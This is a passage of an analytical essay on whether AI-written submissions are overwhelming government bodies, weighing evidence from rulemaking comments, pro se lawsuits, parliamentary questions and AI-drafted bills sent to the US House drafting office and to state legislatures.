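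Reporters were misled, though, and cited 500,000 comments on a proposal about federal grants that had drawn about 164,000. So volume can still matter outside the agency, by attracting press coverage and perhaps the attention of politicians.

Most bills die without a vote, so a similar argument applies to legislatures. Suppose a committee has time to consider 20 bills in a session. If members introduce 600 bills instead of 200, it still considers 20. The extra 400 take some time to draft and file, but they can't become bad law unless they displace better bills. Committee chairs tend to choose bills for political reasons, such as who sponsors them and what the party leadership wants, and easy drafting doesn't change those reasons.

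This argument is in tension with the hope for wider participation. If most text makes no difference, most new participants won't make a difference either. The two are compatible only if institutions are good at finding the useful minority of documents and setting the rest aside.

### When the filters stop working

AI may make that harder. A campaign can word each letter differently to get past the grouping software. Spangher and colleagues found in tests that models were much better at sounding like real commenters than at making the same points, and they warn that further improvement in style could get more comments past agencies' filters. The Administrative Conference noted in 2021 that agencies may struggle to tell computer-generated comments from human ones. AI also makes bills harder to screen, because clumsy drafting no longer reveals a half-formed idea.

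People who doubt that volume matters can reply that officials need to know what a letter argues, and don't need to know who wrote it or match its wording. If 10,000 differently worded letters contain 12 arguments, the agency can answer each argument once. Some evidence suggests that software can sort text by argument. Spangher and colleagues tested their own system on the 2017 repeal of net neutrality rules, which drew about 25 million comments. The system found 88% of the links that an earlier researcher had identified between particular comments and the agency's replies.

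That is impressive, but an agency can lose in court over a single point it failed to answer, so the other 12% could matter. The reply also changes the original claim, that extra text is harmless because officials can ignore it, by requiring software good enough to identify what they can ignore.

One argument that more draft bills are harmless is that even a polished draft still needs an influential sponsor, a hearing and a majority. This argument works well for ordinary bills that wait in a committee's queue, but less well for text that skips the queue, such as floor amendments. Members have less time to check those, so a clause that only looks right is more likely to pass.

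### Where the disagreement lies

Much of the dispute comes down to questions of fact:

1. Is AI causing the growth in submissions? Comment totals were rising steeply long before language models. If other causes explain most of the recent growth too, both the fear of a flood and the hope of wider participation are premature.
2. Do AI drafts save work or move it? A legislator who drafts a bill in ten minutes has saved time overall only if the lawyers who check it don't spend longer putting it right.
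3. Do reviewers do worse when they have more to read? The case for alarm assumes that they miss more. Optimists expect them to skip the right things.
4. Do floods of comments change decisions? If they don't, the main harm is delay and wasted reading. If they do, it matters a great deal who can produce them.
5. Can software read the extra text well enough? The claim that volume is harmless increasingly depends on this.
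6. Would limits on submissions help, and who would bear the cost? People who value effort as a screen might accept a fee or a cap. The theory of administrative burden predicts that a fee would put off the nurse long before it put off the chain of care homes.

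## Is AI causing the growth in submissions?

People certainly use AI to write to public bodies, and in some settings they probably write more often because of it. It is much harder to say how much of the growth AI explains. Counting AI-drafted submissions doesn't measure this, because the count includes comments from lobbyists who would have written anyway and misses letters from people who learned about a deadline from a chatbot but did their own writing.

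### The 84 suspected surges

Schmitz and colleagues ran the broadest search for AI-driven surges, covering 13 areas of government, from tax to public consultations, in 12 countries. They used language models with web search to identify 2,288 services that might be under pressure and gather evidence on them, and a human reviewer decided which to keep. Each case needed a plausible way for AI to make submissions easier, evidence that demand had changed accordingly, and a public statement from the government body or a reputable outside source attributing the change to AI. Fewer than one in 20 candidates passed, leaving 84 cases in 11 jurisdictions.

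Officials blamed AI in 58 of the 84 cases, and only outside sources did so in the other 26. About 60% of the cases involved more submissions, while 90% involved longer or more complex ones. In 87%, a model made it easy to produce sophisticated text, and a person usually did the rest by hand. Typically, then, each submission has become harder to deal with, and counting submissions would not show this.

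Schmitz and colleagues argue that any other explanation would require officials and experts in many countries to have independently made the same mistake. That is a fair point, but their judgments may not be very independent. They read the same news about AI, and an office with a backlog may prefer to blame chatbots rather than its own staffing.

A case could also enter the collection only if someone noticed AI and reported it. This favours free text, because an AI-written letter can look odd, while an AI-completed form looks like any other. *When AI floods government services* (2026), from the Dutch research organisation TNO, invites readers to send in examples of the same problem for a joint database with the Hertie School in Berlin. That database is likely to miss services where nothing happened, because people have little reason to report them.

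Only 25 of the 84 cases have yearly counts, and some of the counts that Schmitz and colleagues chart began rising before ChatGPT was released. They say their method can't show how common these surges are or to what extent AI caused them. About three-quarters of the cases concern public services and courts, so the collection is weaker evidence about policy text than its size suggests.

Schmitz and colleagues judge the strain moderate so far. They found overworked officials and calls for bigger budgets, but less disruption than past mass comment campaigns caused. The German social courts are among the more serious cases, and some of them largely attribute a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025 to AI-generated claims. In the worst-hit services, a submission can win the sender money or oblige officials to do a lot of work, and the difficulty of writing one used to keep numbers down.

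### Two decades of comment totals

Marcum and Paine analysed 19.77 million published comments in 62,432 rulemaking dockets, the files that agencies keep on each proposal. The average number of comments per year rose sixfold between 2000–2007 and 2008–2015, then more than fivefold, to 1.52 million, in 2016–2025. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, about seven years into the last period. The averages show that comments were already growing steeply before ChatGPT, but they can't show whether growth sped up after 2022.

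The growth over this time came from a small number of dockets that attracted enormous responses, not from agencies opening more dockets. Marcum and Paine found that the number of comments per docket has a heavy-tailed distribution that roughly follows a power law, in which the share of dockets with more than x comments falls in proportion to x raised to a negative power. A lognormal curve fits about as well, and a strict power law does not fit recent years, but under either description very large dockets are becoming more common.

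Yearly totals are a poor test of AI's effect because a single controversy can dominate them. About 59% of the comments that Spangher and colleagues collected came from the 2017 net neutrality proceeding. Marcum and Paine attribute the huge net neutrality totals largely to a bot farm, which didn't need a modern language model. Comparing 2017 with a year after ChatGPT's release could wrongly suggest that AI had reduced commenting. The number of comments in a typical docket would be a better guide, because one controversy barely affects it.

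Politics is an obvious explanation for the most recent large dockets. Marcum and Paine point to two proposals that each drew more than 100,000 comments, one on federal grants and one on whom the census counts and where. Earlier versions of both rules attracted little attention, but the new proposals gave people good reason to comment, whether or not they used a chatbot. The grants proposal would put political priorities above scientific peer review, and the census proposal would leave many non-citizens out of the count used to divide House seats among the states.

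Researchers also need to be careful which count they use, because until September 2026 anyone could inflate the total displayed on Regulations.gov. Haddad and Marcum (2026), in *No, There Aren't 500,000 Comments on OMB's Proposed Reg*, doubted the reported total for the grants proposal because the agency was receiving and posting comments at a pace that did not fit a backlog of 450,000. A fall in the displayed totals after September may only reflect the fixing of this flaw. Counts of published comments avoid the problem, although agencies don't publish everything they receive.

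### How researchers estimate AI writing

One way to look for AI's effect is to measure how much of the text it wrote. Some researchers estimate a share for a whole collection of documents without judging any single one. They measure how often certain words appear in human writing from before ChatGPT and in text that they generate with a model, then find the mixture that best matches the new documents:

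observed frequency = (1 − a) × human frequency + a × AI frequency

Here a is the share of AI text. Suppose that people use some word in 1% of sentences and models use it in 5%. If it now appears in 1.6% of sentences, the estimate of a is 15%. Real estimates combine many words, but the example shows how they can go wrong. If people themselves start using the word in 1.4% of sentences, the formula gives an estimate of 10% even if nobody used AI.

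*The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied a method of this kind to 687,241 complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The estimated share of LLM-assisted text rose from a false-positive baseline of 1.5% to 15.3% by August 2023, then to only 17.7% a year later. The share was slightly higher in areas with fewer graduates, which is consistent with the hope that AI widens participation.

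Other researchers classify each document or passage. For *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026) took 1,400 written statements published by the UK Parliament from 2014 to 2020, had a model summarise each one, and had models write new statements from the summaries. Their classifier learned a weight for each word and pair of words, with positive weights for those more typical of the AI versions. It labels a new text as AI-written if the weights of its words and pairs add up to zero or more. The researchers did the same for motions in the Swedish parliament.

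Texts from 2021 can be used to estimate the classifier's false alarm rate, because almost nobody in parliament could have been using a language model then. The classifier flagged only 0.13% of UK statements from that year when it judged each statement as a whole, but 2.35% when it judged paragraphs separately and flagged any statement with at least one suspect paragraph. The second rate is higher because short passages contain fewer clues, and a statement with a dozen paragraphs has a dozen chances to trigger a false alarm.

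The baseline lets a reader correct later figures. If f is the share of human texts that a detector flags by mistake and t is the share of AI texts that it catches, then

true share = (flagged share − f) / (t − f)

By early 2026, the paragraph method flagged 15.5% of UK statements. With a false positive rate (f) of 2.35%, the true share would be about 13% if the classifier caught every statement with AI text, but about 28% if it caught only half. Researchers can measure f on documents that predate AI writing tools. The share of AI-written statements the classifier catches (t) is much harder to measure, because nobody knows which recent documents were written with AI, and t falls when people edit a model's draft.

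### What detectors find in public documents

Several of the newer estimates use Pangram, a commercial classifier that scores a document in sections. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (Atkinson and O'Bryan, 2026) ran it on 3,068 documents from ten US and Chinese government-related sources, and was partly funded by Pangram's maker. Pew Research Center's *Signs of AI authorship are less common in .edu and .gov domains* used an open version of Pangram on English-language web pages. The estimates below measure different things, so the change within each row is more informative than the differences between rows.

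| Study | Material and measure | Early figure | Latest figure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Liang and colleagues | UN press releases, share of text | 3.1% (early 2023) | 13.7% (autumn 2024) |
| Suvanto and colleagues | UK written statements, share flagged as a whole | 0.13% (2021) | 2.1% (early 2026) |
| Suvanto and colleagues | Swedish motions, share flagged as a whole | 0.03% (2021–22) | 6.5% (2025–26) |
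| Atkinson and O'Bryan | Four US government sources, share of text | Near zero (2021) | 5% (early 2026) |
| Atkinson and O'Bryan | Six Chinese official sources, share of text | Near zero (2021) | 7% (early 2026) |
| Pew Research Center | .gov web pages, share flagged | 0.4% (2021) | 0.8% (early 2026) |

Some of these figures are based on very few documents. The latest .gov figure comes from about five flagged pages out of 669. The US figure from Atkinson and O'Bryan is an average across sources, one of which supplied only five documents in 2026. Atkinson and O'Bryan found no sign of AI writing in Federal Register documents that mentioned AI. The highest US score came from an army journal that publishes essays.

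Liang and colleagues saw growth level off in 2024 and suggested that either the people inclined to use AI were already doing so or newer models had become harder to detect. Later figures make a general ceiling look unlikely. In the Pew Research Center data, the flagged share of .com pages rose from 5.5% to 9.4% between the start of 2025 and the start of 2026. The UK figures also jumped in 2026, but Suvanto and colleagues trained their classifier on text from recent models, so it may simply recognise those models' style better than that of the models people were using in 2023.

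Estimates for rulemaking comments are scarcer. The Technology Policy Institute's *AI Isn’t Flooding FCC Comments (At Least Not Yet)*, a post written by a language model, reports a Pangram test of 144 comments in two telecommunications proceedings. Pangram classed 131 as fully human and two as fully AI-generated. The proceedings were technical and mostly attracted companies and advocacy groups, so the results are weak evidence about mass campaigns.

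One satellite company's comment shows how a submission can contain AI text without being an extra submission. Pangram gave low scores to the early sections, where the company described its business and its position on foreign ownership, and scored many of the later, more routine sections above 50%. The company's lawyers probably used a model to finish a document they would have filed anyway.

### Lawsuits without lawyers

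The best evidence that AI increases the number of submissions comes from US federal courts. Lawsuits aren't policy text, but each one starts with a written complaint, and the records go back many years. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) found that people without lawyers brought 16.8% of non-prisoner civil cases in the 2025 fiscal year, up from a long-run average of about 11%. Shah and Levy also ran Pangram, an AI-text detector, on 1,600 complaints. It flagged one of the 800 from before ChatGPT's release, 1% of those from 2023 and 18% of those from early 2026.

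Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, found a similar rise across about 2.8 million filings. The share of cases without a lawyer rose by less than 0.1 percentage points a year before ChatGPT and by three points a year afterwards. The change was gradual, as one would expect if people took up the tools over time. AI-flagged complaints were also more likely to come from people who had not appeared in the sample before, which counts against the idea that a few habitual litigants filed them.

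Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that the rise began in 2021, that household debts were growing, and that the federal government cut back its own enforcement of consumer and civil rights law in 2025, the year of the largest annual jump. Cohen-Sasson's figures support the point about timing. The share had already reached 13.1% in the last four quarters before ChatGPT's release, so nearly a third of the rise from the long-run average had happened by then.

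Financial hardship fits the evidence less well. Among people without lawyers, the share whose filing fee was waived because they could not afford it fell from 42% to 36%. If poverty were driving the surge, that share should have risen. The retreat from federal enforcement is a stronger rival explanation for the surge in 2025.

Georgetown Law also doubts Pangram's accuracy on legal documents and notes that AI detectors can wrongly flag people writing in a second language. These are good reasons not to accuse an individual of using AI, but they don't explain why the share of complaints flagged rose from about 0.1% to 18%, unless the people filing changed enormously.

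Cohen-Sasson reports that filings by people without lawyers rose from an average of 4,152 a quarter before ChatGPT to 6,423 afterwards, an increase of 2,271. In the two types of case where he examined the text, the share flagged as AI-written rose by 9.8 percentage points. If that held for all cases, the rise would amount to about 630 complaints a quarter. Even if AI had prompted all of them, they would explain only a little over a quarter of the growth. AI's full effect could be larger, since the method misses people who edited a draft heavily or asked a chatbot only for advice.

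### Rival causes

Parliaments and agencies have changed in many other ways since 2022. Hansard Society's *Written Parliamentary Questions* (2026) lists AI as one of seven possible reasons why MPs now ask more than twice as many written questions as they used to. The others include easier online submission, more staff, less resistance from clerks, and websites that compare MPs' activity.

If poor answers were driving the increase in questions, follow-ups should make up a growing share of them. That share was 5.4% in the second half of 2024, 7.9% in the first half of 2025 and 6.8% in the second half, so follow-ups explain little of the increase. Early day motions, which MPs use to publicise an issue, have also increased, from an average of 8.5 per sitting day before 2024 to 15.3 in late 2025. The Hansard Society suggests looking for a shared cause. AI could be one, since a model can draft both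 questions and motions, but so could staff numbers or pressure to look busy.

Each explanation predicts a somewhat different pattern:

| Cause | Where growth should appear |
| --- | --- |
| Online filing | Soon after a portal opens, in short and long submissions alike |
| More staff | In the offices that hired |
| Activity rankings | In whatever the rankings count, with less change elsewhere |
| Political conflict | In a few disputed proposals |
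| AI drafting | After 2022, mainly in free text, with longer documents and more first-time senders |

These causes overlap. An MP with more staff also has more people who can use an AI model, and a campaign against a disputed rule may give its supporters an AI tool.

### A comparison that could separate them

Shah and Levy do not claim that AI caused the rise in lawsuits, because everyone online got access to each new model at the same time, leaving no unaffected group for comparison. Researchers can partly get around this by comparing submissions that AI makes much easier with ones it makes only slightly easier. Suppose an office accepts objections as free-text letters or tick-box forms. Between 2022 and 2026, letters grow from 1,000 to 1,800 a year and forms from 1,000 to 1,300. If politics and online filing affected both equally, letters would have reached 1,300 without AI, and the other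 500 would be attributed to AI.

The comparison works only if letters and forms were growing at the same rate before 2022, which researchers can check in older records. It would underestimate AI's effect if chatbots also encouraged people to fill in forms, and overestimate it if people who used to send forms switched to letters. To detect such switching, researchers should also check the combined total.

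Cohen-Sasson comes close to this design. Some federal courts offer standard complaint forms, and the share flagged as AI rose by 4.3 percentage points among complaints on these forms, compared with 13.9 among freely written ones. But these figures measure how much of the writing looks like AI, and a form's fixed wording can hide AI text. Testing whether AI increased the number of lawsuits would require comparing growth in the number of complaints filed with and without forms.

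For rulemaking, researchers could compare individually written comments with copies of form letters in the same docket. Public anger should increase both, while AI should mainly increase the individual comments, because copying a letter already took almost no effort. Campaigns that use AI to reword their letters would spoil the comparison unless researchers grouped comments by argument as well as wording.

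An experiment would give a clearer answer. An agency could notify a large group of people about a proposal, offer AI drafting help to a random half, and count how many in each half submit a comment. In existing survey experiments on AI-assisted comments, researchers ask every participant to write one, so the results can show whether AI improves a comment but not whether it leads more people to submit one.

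## AI-drafted bills in American legislatures

In August 2026, Politico's *AI slop is swamping a House office that drafts US laws* reported that AI drafts were adding to the strain on the office's lawyers, who were already short of time. According to The Next Web's *AI-drafted bills are swamping the House office that writes US laws*, the Politico reporter spoke to eight current and former officials who have worked with the office. One of them, who had advised the office on technology, said that its lawyers spend "more time trying to fix AI-drafted legislation" than they would need to write it from scratch.

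Staff can leave the wording of a bill to the office, so an AI draft mostly replaces a description of what the member wants and some of the conversation that would have followed. Suppose a staffer normally spends an hour on the description and a lawyer spends six hours turning it into a bill. With a chatbot, the staffer finishes in ten minutes, saving 50, but the lawyer needs eight hours to check and repair the draft, two more than before. These numbers are invented, but if the adviser is right, real AI drafts also save staffers time and add to the lawyers' work.

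The adviser's claim is testimony and isn't based on measurement. It compares the time a lawyer spent repairing a draft with an estimate of how long the same lawyer would have taken to write the bill from scratch. People also tend to remember drafts that took hours to fix better than those that needed a few small changes. A lawyer can throw away a hopeless draft and start again, which should limit the loss to the time spent reading it. That option is less useful when the staffer is attached to the wording, or when the draft is the only record of what the member wants.

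Warren Burke, who heads the office, was more cautious in written testimony in March 2026: "In the near term, we are bracing for AI to expand our workload". Burke added that text from outside the office, whether written by a human or a computer, often takes significantly longer to review and revise. Lobbyists' drafts were therefore already creating extra work, and AI increases the number of people who can produce such drafts.

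### What goes wrong in a draft

Politico's interviewees described three kinds of error. Wade Ballou, who led the office from 2016 to 2024, said that AI has trouble choosing the right way to deliver money, such as a grant, tax credit, deduction or exclusion. A credit reduces a person's tax bill directly, while a deduction reduces the income on which the tax is calculated. For someone who pays 22% on their last dollar, a $1,000 credit is worth $1,000 and a $1,000 deduction is worth $220. An exclusion means that a payment doesn't count as income. A grant can reach people who owe no tax. If a staffer requests "$1,000 of tax relief for family carers", more than one of these would fit, and a model that drafts the bill without clarification may use one the member didn't intend.

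Errors in definitions can be just as hard to notice, because a definition that is wrong for one bill can read well and be right for another. For example, a bill that defines "state" as the 50 states can exclude Washington DC and tribal nations from a federal programme.

The third problem is false citations. Ari Hershowitz, a lawyer and technologist who has worked with the office, compared them to putting thousands of bugs into the legal system. Many bills consist largely of instructions for changing existing statutes, such as striking a phrase from a subsection and inserting another. The tax scholar George Yin, quoted in TaxProf Blog's *AI Slop Floods Legislative Counsel After Decades of Declining Congressional Capacity*, called one style of tax bill "just a series of snippets". If an instruction cites the wrong section number, the change applies to the wrong provision or to none.

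Better tools should reduce false citations, since a program can look up whether a section exists, and the office already has software that shows how a bill would alter existing law. But the choice between a credit and a grant depends on what the member wants, and if the request leaves that out, even a perfect drafter can only guess or ask.

Daniel Schuman of the American Governance Institute told Politico that AI is "not capable of drafting legislation that you would want to enact into law". That may be a fair description of what busy offices get from a short prompt, but it is weak evidence about what a current model could do with the relevant statutes and a full account of the policy.

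### A 72% rise or a 5.7% rise

Politico cited a 72% rise in requests to the office. The figure comes from the 2025 testimony of Burke and covers only the first 60 days of the 119th Congress, which began in January 2025, compared with the same days of the 118th, two years earlier. The March 2026 testimony, as The Next Web reports it, covers 13 months and gives a rise of 5.7%. Subtracting the first pair of counts from the second gives the 11 months in between:

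| Requests to the House drafting office | 118th Congress | 119th Congress | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First 60 days | 3,271 | 5,623 | +72% |
| Next 11 months or so | 18,708 | 17,616 | −6% |
| First 13 months | 21,979 | 23,239 | +5.7% |

If Burke counted requests the same way both times, the whole increase came in the first 60 days, and after that the office received fewer requests than it had two years earlier. Politics is a more likely explanation for this pattern than AI. Republicans had just won the White House and both chambers, so members had good reason to send in their plans early. If chatbots had been driving the requests, the increase should have grown during 2025 as models improved and more staff tried them.

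The number of bills introduced has a longer history. It excludes resolutions:

| Congress | Years | House bills introduced |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 114th | 2015–16 | 6,536 |
| 115th | 2017–18 | 7,401 |
| 116th | 2019–20 | 9,067 |
| 117th | 2021–22 | 9,709 |
| 118th | 2023–24 | 10,564 |

OpenAI released ChatGPT about five weeks before the 117th Congress ended. By then, nearly four-fifths of the growth in the table had happened, with the biggest jump in 2019–20. The 118th was the first Congress since 1977 in which members introduced more than 10,000 House bills. Many of the 1977 bills were duplicates, introduced because of limits on co-sponsorship.

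One rival cause is the Supreme Court's 2024 *Loper Bright* decision, which told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. BPC Action, an advocacy group that wants more money for the drafting office, argues that Congress now has to be more explicit when it gives an agency power. More explicit bills take longer to write, whether a person or an AI produces the first draft.

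This doesn't refute the lawyers' complaint, which is about how long each request takes. A count of requests gives a one-page bill with a clear purpose the same weight as 60 pages from a chatbot. In Schmitz and colleagues' terms, the counts show little sign of quantitative flooding after the first 60 days and can't show whether there was qualitative flooding. The office could detect qualitative flooding by logging the hours spent on each request and whether the request came with draft text.

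### More lawyers, less experience

The office also grew from 47 attorneys in 2018 to 73 by April 2025, while their average experience fell from 15.5 years to 12.1, according to Burke. Multiplying the number of attorneys by their average experience gives a total of roughly 730 years in 2018 and 880 in 2025, so combined experience rose by only about a fifth while the number of attorneys rose by 55%. The share of attorneys with at least 30 years of service fell from 19% to 9%.

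According to the March 2026 testimony, there are 78 attorneys, 58% of them in their first decade of service. That is about 15% more attorneys than in 2024, while requests rose 5.7%, so the average request could take about 8% longer without adding to each attorney's workload. If AI drafts took 50% longer than other requests, workloads would start to grow once AI drafts made up about one request in six. Nobody has published the actual share.

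The slack is smaller than this suggests, because the office began with a backlog and new attorneys are slow at first. Burke describes a "training bottleneck" in which the people who know an area of law best also have to teach the newcomers, so hiring can take time away from review before it adds any. To get around this, the office included four of its own former attorneys among 11 hires in the 2025 fiscal year. They could start on drafts immediately and train the others.

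A large share of the work never becomes public. In the 118th Congress, the office prepared 30,494 bills, nearly three times as many as members introduced, and another 21,484 amendments. That is about 760 documents for each of its 68 attorneys over two years, or more than one a day including weekends. Many must be short, but an attorney working at that rate has little time for a draft that takes an extra two hours, and the joint drafting sessions are easy to cut. Burke told appropriators that the workload was already limiting them.

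### How Congress uses the tools

Four staffers who work on drafting told Politico that AI use is becoming routine in the House. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026), which carries Washington Post reporting, says that one Republican aide uses Microsoft's Copilot to write amendments to spending bills, and that a subcommittee used AI to suggest witnesses for a hearing and questions for them. Staff said the tools occasionally invent bills that don't exist.

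In the summer of 2026, the office of Representative Anna Paulina Luna filed an amendment to the annual defence bill with a summary that began with a garbled fragment, a time stamp and the words "Claude responded". A staffer had pasted in a chatbot's answer without cleaning it up. Luna said the office hadn't used AI to write the amendment itself. Even so, a mistake that anybody could have seen at a glance went uncorrected into the public record, and errors such as a wrong cross-reference are much harder to see.

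House guidance allows AI to help write a bill but not to finalise one. This limit works as a safeguard only if someone has time to read the final text. Most staff told the Post they didn't know the rules, and nobody could name anyone either chamber had disciplined for breaking them.

The official tools arrived too late to explain the rush of early 2025. Staff could already use ChatGPT on their own before the House bought 6,000 Copilot licences that summer. The House Subcommittee on Modernization and Innovation heard that 150 members' offices had Copilot licences by late 2025. Other offices could sign up from January 2026. The 13-month count of requests ends in about February 2026, so it can't show how wider access to Copilot affected the workload.

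In *Who Uses AI in Congress?*, the blogger Decker ran the Pangram detector on the full Congressional Record and every bill from the 118th and 119th Congresses. About 26% of "extensions of remarks", the tributes and commentary that members submit in writing, were largely AI-written, compared with 3% of floor speeches. But members who used AI did not introduce more bills once Decker accounted for how many they had introduced before.

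This result is preliminary, and Decker has already withdrawn another result from the same analysis after finding a statistical error. It also leaves out the most relevant quantity, the number of drafts sent to the drafting office's lawyers. About two-thirds of the bills that office prepares are never introduced, so a member's office could send the lawyers twice as many AI drafts and still introduce the same number of bills. Decker's result is still evidence against the simpler fear that AI users are already filling the House's docket. Politico likewise reported that no bill voted on in either chamber had turned out to be entirely AI-written.

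### State legislatures

Some state legislators are much more open than members of Congress about using AI. In South Dakota, Representative Kent Roe runs every bill draft through Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI. Representative Scott Odenbach has asked it for first drafts of bills but couldn't remember which ones. Hult (2026) interviewed both for *Artificial intelligence crept into lawmaking in 2026, prompting excitement — and concern*.

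Roe checks answers by asking the same question ten times and trusting them if nine are very similar. This catches random errors, but a model may make the same mistake about a statute every time. Roe also helped a colleague, John Hughes, fit a proposal for a new class of taxable property into the state's existing tax system. Hughes, a lawyer who doesn't usually work on property tax, told the committee he was "astounded" by the result. A chatbot had made it easier to write a bill that looked ready, but the committee rejected it that morning, which is roughly what people who doubt that volume matters would predict.

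The clearest time saving was in research. Senator Amber Hulse, also a lawyer, had two days to find out how other states treat people who fail to report a suicide threat. She used AI summaries to find the relevant sections of each state's code, and had to read only those. Hulse had done the same sort of survey by hand in law school, so she knew how long it used to take and could judge the results. A colleague used her findings to amend his bill, and nobody had to redo her research later.

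South Dakota's Legislative Research Council reviews every proposal before it joins the session's list of bills. Its head, John McCullough, recently asked a chatbot about an obscure legislative point, and it cited a state law that didn't exist. When he objected, the chatbot apologised and attributed the law to North Dakota, where it didn't exist either. McCullough doesn't expect AI to replace the council's trained reviewers.

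Most of the legislators Hult interviewed were confident that the council's review and the series of votes would catch any errors. That is reasonable for one legislator with one bill, but they all rely on the same people, and South Dakota has the smallest legislative staff in the country, by McCullough's account. A legislator who saves an evening by checking less leaves a reviewer with an extra hour of work. Senator Liz Larson thought standards had already slipped in the past year, with colleagues citing AI answers on the floor that they had only just looked up.

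The Kansas legislators in KMUW's *Some Kansas lawmakers use AI chatbots in the Statehouse* mostly described using chatbots to summarise bills, get background on unfamiliar issues and see which other states had similar laws. One reason was the pace of the session. In February 2026, the state House voted on 113 bills in two days, which would leave less than 11 minutes for each, including debate, even with ten-hour days. Representative Stephanie Sawyer Clayton, who prefers to read testimony herself, thought many colleagues were turning to chatbots because they had no choice.

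A heavy load can therefore cause AI use as well as result from it, so finding high levels of both in a legislature is poor evidence that AI produced the load. The Kansas example also shows that scrutiny can weaken for reasons unrelated to drafting. Sawyer Clayton accused leaders of rushing because candidates for statewide office face limits on fundraising during the session.

Altaf Uddin, the Kansas legislature's technology chief, wants to keep AI out of bill text for now. He is concerned that adding or dropping a single "not" can change what a bill means. Human drafters drop words too, so a comparison of human and AI error rates would settle the matter.

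A 2025 survey by the National Conference of State Legislatures found that 44% of legislative staff used AI tools in their work, up from 20% a year earlier, and that most states had no official policy on using them (Pluribus News, 2025). The survey covers every kind of legislative work, so it gives little indication of how many staff use AI to write bills.

State bill counts grew faster over the same period. The *2025 State Legislative Trends Report* (2025) from Quorum, which sells legislation-tracking software, counted 130,120 new state bills in the first half of 2025. That was 7.1% more than in the first half of 2023, after a rise of 3.8% between 2021 and 2023. If growth had stayed at 3.8%, the 2025 count would have been about 126,000. Even if AI caused all of the acceleration, it would account for only about 4,000 bills, or 3% of the total. One change in a growth rate is also weak evidence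 for any cause, because elections and budgets greatly affect what legislators file.

### Testing model-drafted bills

Experiments could settle a fair amount of the argument, but the public tests so far have examined a different task. George Mason University's *The Potential Role of AI in Legislative Research and Drafting* describes a pilot by Richard Beutel and Art Nicewick on the FoRGED Act, a bill by Senator Roger Wicker to overhaul how the US military buys equipment. The researchers trained ChatGPT and Grok to analyse the existing bill, then asked them to review past defence reforms, predict legal challenges, bring together research and draft notes. A panel that included members of the Senate Armed Services Committee assessed the output.

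The panel often found the summaries and comparisons helpful. It thought the models were weaker at persuasion and at identifying which groups would support or oppose a provision, and it noted that users couldn't always tell from the output where the models lacked information. Panel members also worried that staff would start to prefer small changes over bold reforms, because AI is good at refining what already exists.

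The university concludes that AI could save legislative staff time and money, but it gives no timings. It also did not ask a drafting lawyer in the pilot to turn a model's text into a bill fit to introduce. The project's statement of purpose, George Mason University's *Goal of the FoRGED Act Collaboration Website* (2025), is about "analyzing and interpreting legislative bills". The pilot therefore offers some support for using AI to study a bill, as Hulse did with other states' laws, but does not address the complaint from the House drafting office. The models are also at least a year and a half old.

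The House drafting office could run a better test fairly cheaply. It could take 60 proposals and have staff prepare each request both as a one-page description of the policy and as a full AI draft. Lawyers would receive one version of each at random, log their hours and produce a finished bill. Other lawyers, who didn't know which bills had started as AI drafts, would then look for errors. Researchers would also need to record the staffers' time, since the claim that AI saves work is about the total. If bills that started from AI text took longer and had as many errors, the adviser who spoke to Politico would be right. If they took longer but had fewer errors, the extra time might be worth it.

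*House Conservatives Use 'Byrd Bot' AI Tool to Craft Budget Plan* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that the Republican Study Committee, a group of conservative House Republicans, developed a narrower tool, the "Byrd Bot," to go through documents and generate text that complies with the Senate's Byrd Rule. The rule requires provisions to have a budgetary effect when they are in a budget bill that needs only a simple majority in the Senate. The Senate parliamentarian advises on which provisions qualify, so an outside expert could check the bot's drafts against a fairly definite standard, which is possible for few bills.

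### Policy before text

Drafting in Congress used to start much later in the process. TaxProf Blog puts the Politico story in context with *Constituencies and Control in Statutory Drafting* (2019), for which Shu-Yi Oei and Leigh Osofsky interviewed government tax counsels. In the older practice, members of the tax committee and their staff made the main policy choices, and a few specialists controlled the wording.

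The process might begin with a "conceptual markup", in which members worked through the policy without any statutory text. Ward Hussey, the House's legislative counsel and main tax drafter for much of the postwar period, would then question the staff about their choices, the consequences, and other ways to reach the same goal. Hussey and a colleague, John Buckley, wrote the bill only after that, so questions such as whether the money should be a credit or a grant would have come up before there was any text to correct.

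The House tax committee gave up purely conceptual markups in the mid-1990s, when its chair, Bill Archer, began to require legislative language first. Outside groups also supplied more proposals, and more people gained control over the text. Expert staff also became scarcer elsewhere in Congress, and Noveck (2025) told a House subcommittee that committee staffs are about 40% smaller than in 1980. The drafting office has grown while fewer people remain to settle the policy, so its lawyers may now get questions that others would once have answered.

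The account explains why an AI draft can be more trouble than no draft. Forty pages of statutory text contain hundreds of decisions, and a lawyer can't tell which ones the member made and which ones the model filled in. If the member sends a one-page description instead, the lawyer can see what is still undecided. Tax is a special case, though, with an unusually strong group of specialists, and retired drafters may remember the old days fondly.

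TaxProf Blog suggests that AI could be the endpoint of this long loss of skill, but could also help. If a model is the only step between an idea and a bill, the result will probably be slop. If staff use it in a back-and-forth, it might do part of what Hussey did. A staffer could tell the model to hold off on statutory text and first ask the questions a drafter would ask: who qualifies, which existing law the bill would change, who enforces it, and what happens when the money runs out. The lawyer would then receive the answers and a list of what the member hasn't decided.

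Current models can ask such questions, but getting real answers is harder. A 24-year-old aide often can't decide on the member's behalf whether tribal nations should be eligible, and can easily accept whatever the model suggests. The lawyer then receives the model's guesses in a neater form. Offices also have reason to want text early, since they can show a constituent or potential co-sponsor a draft bill but not a list of unanswered questions.

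## Rules and memos drafted by officials with AI

A congressional aide who sends an AI draft to the House drafting office saves time but may create more work for the office's lawyers. An agency that drafts its own rules with AI both saves the writing time and does the extra checking, so its managers have more reason to notice if the checking takes longer than the writing used to. But they can also cut the checking short, which shifts the burden to the people who have to read or obey the rules.

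### Twenty minutes at the Department of Transportation

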